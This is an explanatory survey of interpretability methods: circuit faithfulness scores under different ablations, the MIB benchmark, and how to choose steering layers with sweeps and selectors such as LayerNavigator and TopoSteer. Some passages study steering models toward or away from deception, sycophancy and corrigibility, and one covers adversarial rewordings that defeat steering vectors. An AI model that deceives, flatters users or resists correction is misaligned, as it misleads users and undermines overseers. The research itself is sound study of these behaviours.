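*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, examines how much a circuit's score depends on the test rather than the circuit. It lists six choices that define the ablation, including whether to ablate components, connections or entire paths, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven well-known studies each used a different combination of these choices.

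The two-name circuit in GPT-2 small originally scored 87% of the full model's logit difference, measured with whole components outside the circuit ablated to their mean values. Under other reasonable methods, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Insert values from another prompt instead of a mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components |
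| Ablate at every token position instead of only the specified ones | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

Ablating connections at specific token positions is the test that best matches the circuit its discoverers described, and the median under that test was well over 100%. The original 87% therefore depended partly on the choice of test.

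Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. They were higher when the right answer was the second of the two names in the prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of that spread must come from small denominators, but a circuit that matches the model only on average is a weak explanation of how the model handles any one sentence.

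For a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, the inserted value mattered even more. The circuit never gave the right answer when the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport, but it did far better with mean values. The lowest expected score also differs between the two tests. Ablating the whole model with mean values leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy, while inserting another athlete's activations supplies a wrong answer and leaves it at 0%.

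A tiny transformer with a known program shows why no single method of replacing a connection's values is correct. At each position, the model computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The connection appears unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another prompt, because the position information stays intact, but essential when they are replaced with zeros, which destroy that information. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model because researchers had compared circuits found using values from another prompt with a reference circuit based on zeros. With a matching reference, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

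A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with its ablation method. Zero ablation is needed to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, while replacement values from similar prompts are better for studying only the choice between names. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* instead inserts the constant that harms the model least, and reports smaller circuits with lower loss than other ablations gave. This reduces the damage from an arbitrary replacement, but it still tests something different from replacement with values from a matched prompt.

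An average can also hide outright failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which circuits' outputs differed most from the full model's, measured by KL divergence. The circuits for the two-name and Python documentation tasks behaved differently from the model even on ordinary inputs from the tasks they were supposed to explain. Reporting the worst prompts alongside the average takes little extra work, since the analyst has already computed the outputs of both the circuit and the full model.

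### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods under fixed conditions. It specifies the models, the prompts and their corrupted partners, and keeps a private test set for submissions. Because any single circuit size would be arbitrary, a method has to supply circuits of many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections, the two scores are

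$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over those sizes, and lower is better. The benchmark approximates both from a limited number of sizes.

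CPR and CMD can disagree, as the four-component example shows. Averaged over the four sizes, signed ranking has the better CPR, at 1.38 against 0.75. Absolute ranking has the better CMD, at 0.25 against 0.38 (lower is better), because signed ranking overshoots at two sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding what makes the model perform well and CMD for explaining its full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

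CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying harmful components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method which gives these components high absolute scores will include them early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its CMD. In the example, this happens when the circuit has two components. Absolute ranking is then 0.83 away from the full model and signed ranking only 0.67, even though the components that absolute ranking selects, A and C, do have the two largest effects. With three components the order reverses, because absolute ranking has added B. The penalty therefore depends on how soon a method adds the helpful components that offset the harmful ones, so the faithfulness curve over all sizes is more informative than its average.

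In the benchmark's original comparison, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the connections located circuits best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a newer attribution method that treats parts of the model's computation as constant during the backward pass, on Llama 3.1. Averaged over three random seeds, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The competing scores came from the original benchmark paper. The comparison covers one model family and only CMD, so RelP's circuits may resemble the full model more closely than other methods' circuits without being the best at performing the tasks.

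## Choosing a steering layer by trying every layer

A layer sweep directly tests where adding a vector changes a model's behaviour most, by steering at every layer in turn and comparing the effects. Patching doesn't show this, though it can narrow down where the model computes an answer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports a sweep on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which later studies have adapted.

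### The basic sweep

Contrastive activation addition needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Panickssery and colleagues built these pairs from multiple-choice questions with two options. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "Yes, I consent" as option A and "No, I don't consent" as option B. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with "A" and the other with "B".

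1. Set aside validation questions that play no part in computing the vectors.
2. At each layer $l$, save the residual stream at the answer letter for both prompts in each of $N$ pairs, and average the differences:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,l}^{+} - h_{i,l}^{-}\right)$$

3. Add $v_l$ to the stream after layer $l$ at every position after the user's prompt, once with a strength of 1 and once with a strength of −1.
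4. Compute $B_l(\alpha)$, the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, and take the effect of the layer as $E_l = B_l(1) - B_l(-1)$.
5. Choose the layer with the largest effect, then try other strengths there.

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer for seven behaviours, with 50 test questions for each. Testing one behaviour at two steering strengths in a 32-layer model takes 3,200 forward passes, which is practical because each pass only has to predict one token. In the 7B model, the effect was largest at layer 13 and nearby layers for all seven behaviours. In the 13B model, it was usually largest at layer 14 or 15.

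Such a peak is clearer when the behaviour responds strongly to steering. At layer 13 of the 13B model, the probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts changes to the model) rose from 0.45 at strength −1 to 0.83 at strength 1. The probability of the sycophantic answer, which agrees with the user regardless of the facts, rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, and it was 0.63 without steering. Suppose the difference between two layers' effects has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. With 50 questions, the standard error of the average difference is $0.3/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.04$, as large as the effect on sycophancy, so the layer with the highest score for such a behaviour may be the best only by chance. An analyst should therefore report the range of layers that score about equally well, and treat a single best layer as a convenient choice from that range.

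### Making strengths comparable

Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for different behaviours the same length, but deliberately kept the differences in length between layers. They acknowledge that using the same multiplier at every layer could have skewed their choice of layer, because the residual stream generally grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers.

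Mean-difference vectors also change length with depth, so the relative strength of a push depends on both lengths. In the notation of *How Far Can You Steer?*,

$$\eta(\alpha, l) = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_l}{r_l}$$

where $m_l$ is the length of the steering vector at layer $l$ and $r_l$ is the average length of the unsteered residual stream there. If $m_l$ and $r_l$ grew at the same rate, $\alpha = 1$ would be an equally large push at every layer.

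The hypothetical numbers below show how a difference in growth can change the choice of layer. We assume that the logit difference shifts in proportion to the steering strength, which holds at best when the strength is small.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Length of the steering vector | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Relative strength at $\alpha = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
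| Shift in logit difference at $\alpha = 1$ | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| $\alpha$ needed for a relative strength of 0.20 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Shift in logit difference at that strength | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

At $\alpha = 1$, layer 10 looks best and layer 22 worst. At equal relative strength the order reverses.

Comparing layers at equal relative strength still ignores how much damage the push does at each layer. If layer 22 produced broken text above a relative strength of 0.10, its largest usable shift would be 1.00. Layer 16 would then be the better choice if it stayed fluent up to 0.20. The fairest comparison varies the strength at every layer and takes each layer's largest effect within a fixed limit on side effects, measured, for example, by the KL divergence on neutral text that Sadeghi and Becker used.

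*How Far Can You Steer?* searches in two stages to save computation. It first tests every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 to find the layer with the largest effect. It then tests nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each layer in a nine-layer window around that layer. For each layer in the window, it adds the best gain in the positive direction to the best gain in the negative direction, and it selects the layer with the highest total. In a 32-layer model, this means testing 118 combinations of layer and nonzero strength, compared with 256 if every strength were tested at every layer.

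The smaller search can miss the best layer because its first stage still uses the same $\alpha$ at every layer. In the example above, the first stage would pick layer 10, so the second would cover only layers 6 to 14 and never test higher strengths at layers 16 and 22. *How Far Can You Steer?* also selects the layer only by its effect on the target behaviour. It considers damage to other capabilities only when it sets the strength, before a final test on new data. It would therefore pass over a layer with a slightly smaller effect and far fewer side effects.

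A sweep also changes both the layer the vector comes from and the layer it is added to. To separate the two, Panickssery and colleagues took the vector from layer 13 of the 7B model and added it at other layers. It worked at many of them, and at some earlier layers it had a larger effect than at layer 13. The residual stream has a smaller norm at earlier layers, so the same vector changes it proportionally more, which may explain part of the difference.

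The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information in further processing. The growth of the residual stream is unlikely to explain the drop by itself, because at 4.5% per layer the stream vector would be only about 19% longer at layer 17 than at layer 13.

### Asking the model whether a behaviour is present

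The multiple-choice sweep measures which answer the model prefers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) instead measured whether steering changes how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classifies a conversation. They studied three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy.

The data again came in pairs. For deception, the assistant began stating the same true fact in both examples, and only the system prompt differed, describing the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. For high stakes, each pair had one user message about a serious situation and one about a trivial version of it. For sycophancy, a professor stated a false belief, and the assistant either agreed or gave the right answer.

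Bajwa and Poesio scaled each steering vector so that strength 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. For a mean-difference vector, this is the unscaled difference between the two averages. For a vector found by another method, such as training a classifier, the averages can match only along that vector's direction. Strength 1 therefore means one full gap between the averages at every layer, but the relative size of that gap can vary. It could be 20% of the stream's length at one layer and 8% at another.

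To measure the effect, they gave the model two worked examples followed by a transcript and a question, such as whether the assistant in the dialogue was being deceptive. They steered only the transcript's tokens and recorded $D = P(\text{YES}) - P(\text{NO})$ at the final position. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}}^{-} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}$$

where $D^{-}$ and $D^{+}$ are the averages for unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour, and $D_{\text{steered}}^{-}$ is the average for steered transcripts without it. This is the same calculation as normalised recovery in patching, so small denominators inflate it in the same way. One of the reported values for high stakes is −4.30. Since $D$ can change by at most 2, the unsteered classes there must have differed by less than 0.47.

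For the sweep, Bajwa and Poesio took training transcripts without the behaviour and added the mean-difference vector at one layer at a time, with a strength of 1. Because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, they summed the NIE over every run of five consecutive layers and chose the run with the highest total. This gave layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for both high stakes and sycophancy. In later tests they steered all five layers together, each with its own vector.

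The steered model also wrote replies, which another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. The table shows the results for mean-difference vectors at strength 1, with each score averaged over 24 replies.

| Test | NIE | Judged behaviour, before and after steering | Judged coherence, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play scenarios | 0.13 | 6.71 → 7.12 | 6.25 → 6.83 |
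| High stakes, messages like those in training | 1.54 | 4.08 → 5.88 | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72 | 1.67 → 1.92 | 6.21 → 5.79 |
| Sycophancy, subjects used in training | −0.53 | 1.08 → 9.71 | 8.58 → 2.88 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | −0.92 | 1.04 → 9.42 | 8.17 → 4.17 |

On real conversations, steering moved the model's yes-or-no answer most of the way towards "high-stakes" but hardly changed what it wrote. For sycophancy, steering made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, but the judge scored the steered model's own replies as almost completely sycophantic.

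The high sycophancy scores should be treated with caution, because the only strength that seemed to produce sycophancy also made the replies much less coherent. At strength 0.5, the replies were coherent but not sycophantic. At strength 2, the coherence and sycophancy scores fell to the minimum of 1.00 on both sycophancy tests. Bajwa and Poesio also did not check the judge against human raters.

A steering direction for sycophancy produced a different mismatch. It came from a classifier that learned which tokens to weight most. On the training subjects at strength 2, the NIE was 0.81, but the judged score rose only from 1.08 without steering to 1.17.

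Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the right measure depends on the purpose. The NIE can be used to study how the model classifies a conversation, but changing what the model writes requires testing its writing. They chose their windows by NIE alone, so other layers might have changed the replies more.

That sweep also used only positive strengths, so a layer's measured effect can have little to do with the vector's direction. On the role-play test, the NIE was 0.35 at strength 2 and 0.12 at strength −2, so pushing the opposite way moved the answer in the same direction. Subtracting the effect at negative strength, as in $E_l$ above, removes the part common to both signs.

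### Scoring the sweep by generated text

*PERSONA* (2026) chose its steering layer by judging the text directly. It steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten vectors, one for each end of five personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness. GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to held-out questions from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the trait. Steering at layer 20 gave the highest average score, 71.4, and was best for eight of the ten vectors.

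*PERSONA* tested only layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of the model's 28, so the result points to a region around layer 20. A layer between 16 and 24 that the sweep skipped could be better. The sweep also kept the strength at 1 throughout. Judging the text does not correct for pushing some layers harder than others, so the result could have the same skew as a multiple-choice sweep with a constant multiplier.

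An analyst can use a next-token sweep to choose which layers to test with judged text. The disagreement in Bajwa and Poesio's results is a reason to include one or two layers that scored poorly in the sweep. If those layers change the text more than the top-scoring layers do, the next-token measure was the wrong way to choose layers for this behaviour.

### Steering one layer or several

*PERSONA* concludes that one well-chosen layer is enough for control, although this sweep compared single layers only with one another. Whether several layers would work better is hard to settle by trial, because a model with $L$ layers has

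$$2^L - 1$$

possible sets of layers to steer. For 32 layers this is about 4.3 billion. At one second per test, trying them all would take 136 years, before any variation in strength. Restricting the search to unbroken runs of layers leaves 528 sets, and fixing the length at five leaves 28.

Researchers therefore usually test runs of consecutive layers. The number of possibilities grows in the same way for a method that improves a prediction by contrasting the last layer with an earlier one. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this method with only four ranges of candidate layers per model.

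In their search, Bajwa and Poesio added up the effects of single layers instead of testing layers together. This assumes that the effects are roughly additive, but their sycophancy results suggest otherwise. Layers 6 to 10 had the highest summed effect at strength 1 on training transcripts. When Bajwa and Poesio steered all five layers together at that strength on held-out transcripts, the NIE was −0.53, the opposite of the intended effect. At strength 0.5, it was 0.19.

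The size of the combined push may explain the reversal. The residual stream accumulates the added vectors, so after the fifth layer it contains the sum of all five. If the vectors had equal lengths and pointed the same way, strength 1 at each layer would push the stream by five class gaps. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from nearby layers resemble each other, so the actual push may have been several times the one class gap that strength 1 is supposed to represent.

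Comparing one layer at strength 1 with five layers at strength 1 is therefore not a fair test of whether steering several layers helps. Steering each of the five layers at strength 0.2 is a better starting point. The analyst should then adjust the strengths until both versions disturb neutral text equally, and measure which one changes the behaviour more. An analyst who has used summed effects to shorten the list of windows should also rerun the best few with all their layers steered together.

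### Using the same layer in another model

A sweep on one model would be more useful if its result carried over to others. Because models have different numbers of layers, *How Far Can You Steer?* also reports each layer's fractional depth, $l/(L-1)$, where $l$ is the layer's index, counting from zero, and $L$ is the number of layers.

Fractional depth is only a rough guide to the best layer. Layer 13 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B has a fractional depth of 0.42, which corresponds to about layer 16 in the 40-layer 13B model, where Panickssery and colleagues usually found the best layer at 14 or 15. The same fraction gives layer 11 in Qwen2.5-7B, but *PERSONA* found layer 20 better than layer 10. The two studies steered different behaviours and used different measures, so the gap cannot be attributed to the model alone, but it does show that a layer borrowed from another study could be a poor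 choice.

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested carry-over on a much larger scale, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used function vectors and task vectors, which aim to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples, and the analyst adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the residual stream saved from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the residual stream in the new run.

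The vector was tried at every layer of each model on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The best range of layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often scored high at the best layer but low on average across all layers, so a small error in the choice of layer could remove most of the effect.

Even with the best layer for each case, task vectors reached 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors reached that level in 20% of combinations with the original settings, and in 52% once Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues also searched over the strength and the number of heads. The improvement suggests that some apparent failures came from settings tuned on other models. The original settings always used a strength of 1, but many models needed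 a different value.

These methods differ from contrastive activation addition, so the results don't show how much its best layer varies between model families, but they make it unsafe to assume that a layer that works well in one family will work well in another. Computing new vectors and running a next-token sweep on the new model takes little work compared with dealing with a failed deployment, and a published layer is most useful as a starting point for the search.

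### Reworded inputs

The best layer can also depend on the wording of the examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested this on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about behaviours such as conscientiousness. They replaced words with synonyms, changed characters, or had another language model choose replacement words. With each method, they searched for a version that kept the meaning but made the steered model less likely to give the intended answer.

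Le and Le reworded the examples, recomputed the steering vectors, and selected a layer with LayerNavigator, which ranks layers from their activations without steering. Across the three models and three behaviours in their main comparison, the selected layer for mean-difference vectors moved by 0.67 to 6.67 layers on average. For vectors that follow the direction of greatest variation in the activations, it moved by up to 20 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

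A change in the selector's choice doesn't by itself mean that the best layer has changed. Le and Le also found the best layer by steering at every one, and their figures show that it can move too. For a religious persona in Qwen3-14B, the selector's choice was 1 layer from the best with the original examples and 8.7 layers from it on average after rewording. Its own choice had moved by only 0.67 layers. The best layer must therefore have moved by at least

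$$8.7 - 1 - 0.67 \approx 7$$

layers on average. The same calculation gives at least 11 layers for conscientiousness. These are large shifts in a 40-layer model.

Le and Le's rewordings probably had a larger effect than ordinary typos and paraphrases would, because each search aimed to defeat a particular steering vector at a particular layer. This would also tend to make other layers look better by comparison. The results are a warning about the worst case. An analyst can test the effect of ordinary rewording by repeating the sweep on paraphrased validation questions. If the best layer changes, a layer that does reasonably well on both the original and paraphrased questions is a safer choice than the best layer for either set.

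## Predicting a steering layer from activations alone

A layer selector can rank layers without steering the model, using only the activations that the analyst has already stored to build the steering vector. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents one such selector and reports that it needs no extra data and adds negligible computation.

How much work a selector saves depends on the tests it replaces. Testing each layer of a 32-layer model separately is a small job, but there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers from 32, and testing them all on 50 questions at two steering strengths would take 496,000 forward passes. Sun and colleagues accept that held-out tests are straightforward for a single layer, and offer their selector mainly for choosing several. A selector also saves more work if each test requires scoring written responses.

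### Rules that accept or reject each layer

An early rule, in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), trains a classifier on each layer's activations, ranks the layers by its accuracy, and steers the top few. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set a threshold instead. They sort prompts by whether the model already shows the behaviour, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering vector. They then use that vector as a classifier on the same prompts. If it correctly flags TP prompts, wrongly flags FP and misses FN, its score is

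$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

They steer at every layer where $F_1$ exceeds 0.7, reasoning that a vector that doesn't separate the two groups at some layer probably doesn't represent the behaviour there.

A threshold of 0.7 is easier to pass than it looks, because the rule tests the vector on the same examples used to compute it. If the activations varied equally in 100 independent dimensions and the analyst assigned 100 prompts to each group at random, the vector would still get an $F_1$ of about 0.76 on those prompts, although it would do no better than chance on new ones. Unequal groups can also inflate the score. If 80% of the prompts show the behaviour, a classifier that flags every prompt gets 0.89. Scoring the vector on equal-sized groups of prompts that weren't used to compute it would fix both problems.

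Vogels and colleagues varied the threshold on Gemma-2-2B and found that steering became less effective above about 0.8, which they attribute to steering too rarely. In their main tests on next-token answers, with seven datasets and six models, the full method had an average rank of 1.67 among four methods, compared with 2.52 for contrastive activation addition at a strength of 1.5. But the full method also adjusts the strength at every token, so this result is only weak evidence about the layer rule.

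Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use the signs of the class averages. They first compute the mean difference at each layer, and keep the one that is most similar on average to those of all the layers. Call its direction $\hat d$. If $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ are the average activations at layer $l$ with and without the behaviour, they steer at that layer only if

$$(\mu_l^{+}\cdot\hat d)\,(\mu_l^{-}\cdot\hat d) < 0$$

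In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, activations for harmful and harmless prompts were both near zero along $\hat d$ in the early layers. They moved to opposite sides of zero in the middle layers and stayed there in the late layers, but with less separation.

The result of this rule depends on where zero lies. Class averages of 3 and 1 fail, while averages of 0.1 and −0.1 pass, even though the first pair is ten times as far apart. This dependence on zero may suit the method the rule was designed for, which rotates activations around zero, but it suits ordinary steering less well, because adding a vector shifts an activation by the same amount wherever zero is.

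### How far apart the classes are

The discriminability index $d'$ measures how well two groups separate along a line. The analyst projects every activation onto the steering vector and divides the distance between the class averages by the typical spread within a class. In its usual form,

$$d' = \frac{m^{+}-m^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{+}^2+s_{-}^2)}}$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of each class's projections.

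Interest in $d'$ as a guide to layers follows from work on why steering fails. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

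Two properties of the stored activations, $d'$ and directional agreement, predicted on which datasets steering would work well. Directional agreement is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's own difference. Datasets with high values had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The two properties were correlated, so these results don't separate their contributions.

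Braun and colleagues compared several datasets but steered only at layer 13. A behaviour that separates well at that layer may be easy to steer there, but the layer with the best separation isn't necessarily the best one to steer. Layers also differ in how much computation comes after them, which $d'$ doesn't measure.

Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that $d'$ reliably identified the best steering layer on five multiple-choice datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT. On datasets with a high $d'$, an activation's position between the class averages also predicted whether steering would work on that example. The results are encouraging, but they come from one model.

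Braun and colleagues report that steering vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. A ranking of layers based on a few dozen pairs could therefore change depending on which pairs are sampled.

### LayerNavigator

LayerNavigator, the selector of Sun and colleagues, adds a measure of separation to a measure of agreement:

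$$S_l = D_l + C_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{B_l}{B_l+W_l}, \qquad C_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_l^i, v_l)$$

Here $\delta_l^i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and $v_l$ is the average of those differences. $B_l$ is the variation between the two classes along $v_l$, and $W_l$ is the variation within them. $D_l$ is close to 1 when nearly all the variation lies between the classes. $C_l$ is 1 when every pair's difference points in the same direction.

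$D_l$ contains the same information as $d'$. For classes of equal size,

$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2+4}$$

Ranking layers by either measure therefore gives the same order, as long as the activations are prepared the same way. The formula also shows that $D$ levels off as $d'$ grows. Raising $d'$ from 2 to 4 increases $D$ from 0.5 to 0.8, but raising it from 10 to 20 increases $D$ only from 0.96 to 0.99. Among layers that all separate the classes well, differences in the sum therefore come mostly from agreement.

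### TopoSteer

*TopoSteer* scores a layer by how widely the pairs' differences are scattered. Each difference is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the residual stream. The selector joins all $N$ points into a minimum spanning tree, the network of straight links that connects every point with the smallest total length. If $w(e)$ is the length of link $e$, the score is

$$s_l = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{MST}(\Delta_l)} w(e)$$

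where $\Delta_l$ is the set of differences at layer $l$. A longer tree means a higher rank. Before computing the differences, the selector standardises the activations. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a few large coordinates do not dominate the distances. It uses the standardised values only for ranking, and steers with the ordinary mean difference.

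A mean-difference vector is the average of the differences between paired activations, so *TopoSteer* argues that a selector should examine those differences. $D_l$ treats the two classes as separate clouds and ignores which activations form a pair. $C_l$ uses the pairs, but only the directions of their differences, so it stays the same even if some differences are ten times as long as others, whereas tree length captures that variation.

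A proof also shows that if the class averages stay fixed while the variation between examples grows, tree length rises and $D_l$ falls. The two scores can therefore rank layers in opposite orders. The proof does not show that the layer with more variation is the better one to steer, so the evidence for choosing layers with longer trees has to come from experiments.

### Two layers with the same steering vector

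A one-dimensional example without standardisation shows how the rules differ. Suppose layers X and Y have four pairs each, and every negative example has an activation of 0. Each positive example's activation then equals the difference within its pair.

| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| Average difference (the steering vector) | 2 | 2 |
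| $F_1$, with the boundary halfway between the class averages | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Product of the class averages | 0 | 0 |
| $d'$ | 40 | 2.5 |
| Separation, $D$ | 0.998 | 0.615 |
| Agreement, $C$ | 1 | 1 |
| LayerNavigator, $D + C$ | 1.998 | 1.615 |
| Tree length | 0.2 | 3.0 |

In one dimension, the tree joins neighbouring points, so its length is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 for X and 1 + 1 + 1 for Y. The $F_1$ threshold accepts both layers. The sign rule rejects both because a product of 0 is not negative. Subtracting 1 from every activation would make the sign rule accept both without changing the other scores in the table. $d'$ and LayerNavigator rank X first, and tree length ranks Y first.

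Intuitively, layer X seems the better choice, because adding 2 to a negative example there puts it within 0.1 of its positive partner, while the same step at layer Y can miss the partner by 1.5. The example gives no reason why Y should respond better to steering.

Standardisation doesn't reverse the order here, as the tree lengths become 0.20 and 2.35. However, *TopoSteer* derives the odd general result that wider separation between the classes shortens the standardised tree, because it increases the standard deviation used as the divisor. If layer Y's positive examples all moved 2 units further from the negative ones, its unstandardised tree would still measure 3.0, but its standardised length would fall to 1.39, and the selector would rank the layer lower.

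An outlier can also lengthen the tree. Differences of 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 4.25 have an average of 2 and a tree length of 3.0, the same as layer Y, though three of the four differences are identical. *TopoSteer* therefore reports the longest link's share of the total, which is 100% here and 33% for layer Y. When the share is high, an analyst should check whether a single pair, or a gap between two groups of pairs, accounts for the score.

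Yes-or-no questions produce such groups. If "Yes" matches the behaviour in half the questions and "No" in the other half, each difference includes the gap between the two answer words, added in one half and subtracted in the other. These gaps cancel in the average but split the differences into two clusters. *TopoSteer* found such clusters, with 350 pairs in each, at all 32 layers of the model it examined. On the one task it shows in detail, removing the direction that separated the clusters left the five highest-ranked layers unchanged, so the clusters did not determine the choice of layer on that task.

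### How the selectors compare in practice

*TopoSteer* compares the selectors on six persona tasks and five models. It builds the vectors from about 700 pairs per task, steers at a strength of 1, and measures the average probability of the persona-matching answer on 100 held-out questions. The table gives the results in percent for steering one layer. "Separation only" ranks layers by how well they separate the classes, without the agreement term. The unit-length version of TopoSteer scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

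| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separation only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 70.46 | 72.79 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 80.04 | 79.73 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 63.88 | 61.12 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.58 | 85.91 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 83.10 | 82.78 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |

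A randomly chosen layer is the most useful baseline. On Llama-8B, steering at a random layer gains 2.4 points over the unsteered model, compared with 5.8 for TopoSteer. On Qwen-7B, every selector scores within half a point of the random layer, so picking a layer carefully made almost no difference. LayerNavigator and both versions of TopoSteer beat the random layer on all five models, though some margins are tiny.

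Choosing the layer by separation alone did worse than choosing one at random on three of the five models. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Hundia and colleagues, since ranking layers by separation should give much the same order as ranking them by $d'$. The two studies used different models and datasets, and may have prepared the activations differently. Until someone tests both measures on the same model, it is doubtful whether $d'$ can be used to choose the layer on a new one.

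*TopoSteer* also steered two and three layers at once, which makes 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. It reports ten wins, four losses and a tie, but that count uses whichever version of TopoSteer did better in each case. The standard version alone has seven wins, seven losses and a tie. Averaged over all 15 cases, it scores 78.9%, LayerNavigator 78.8% and random layers 77.5%. On this evidence, the standard version and LayerNavigator are about equally good, and both are slightly better than choosing layers at random.

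The unit-length version reaches ten wins by itself and averages 81.5%. Much of its lead over LayerNavigator comes from Qwen-3B. For a single layer, it leads by 7.5 points on that model but by only 0.1 points on average over the other four.

The Qwen-3B result calls for caution. When steering three layers toward the persona of a conscientious assistant, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.58%, while the unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.86%. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so the latter are at the very end of the network, where a vector acts almost directly on the next-token scores. A gain on one-word answers may therefore not carry over to longer text. The comparison also used the same strength at every layer, so the selectors may have differed in how much they steered the model as well as in which layers they chose.

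The success of the unit-length version is puzzling for another reason. Once every difference has length 1, a long tree means that the differences point in many directions. This is nearly the opposite of what LayerNavigator's agreement term measures, and Braun and colleagues found that differences agree in datasets that steer well. Their finding and the tree result could both be true, because theirs compares datasets and the tree result compares layers. But no one has explained why disagreement between pairs should mark a good layer.

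Small differences in the table may also be noise. Each average covers 600 questions, so if the difference between two selectors had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.8 points. Most of the gaps on Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B are smaller than that.

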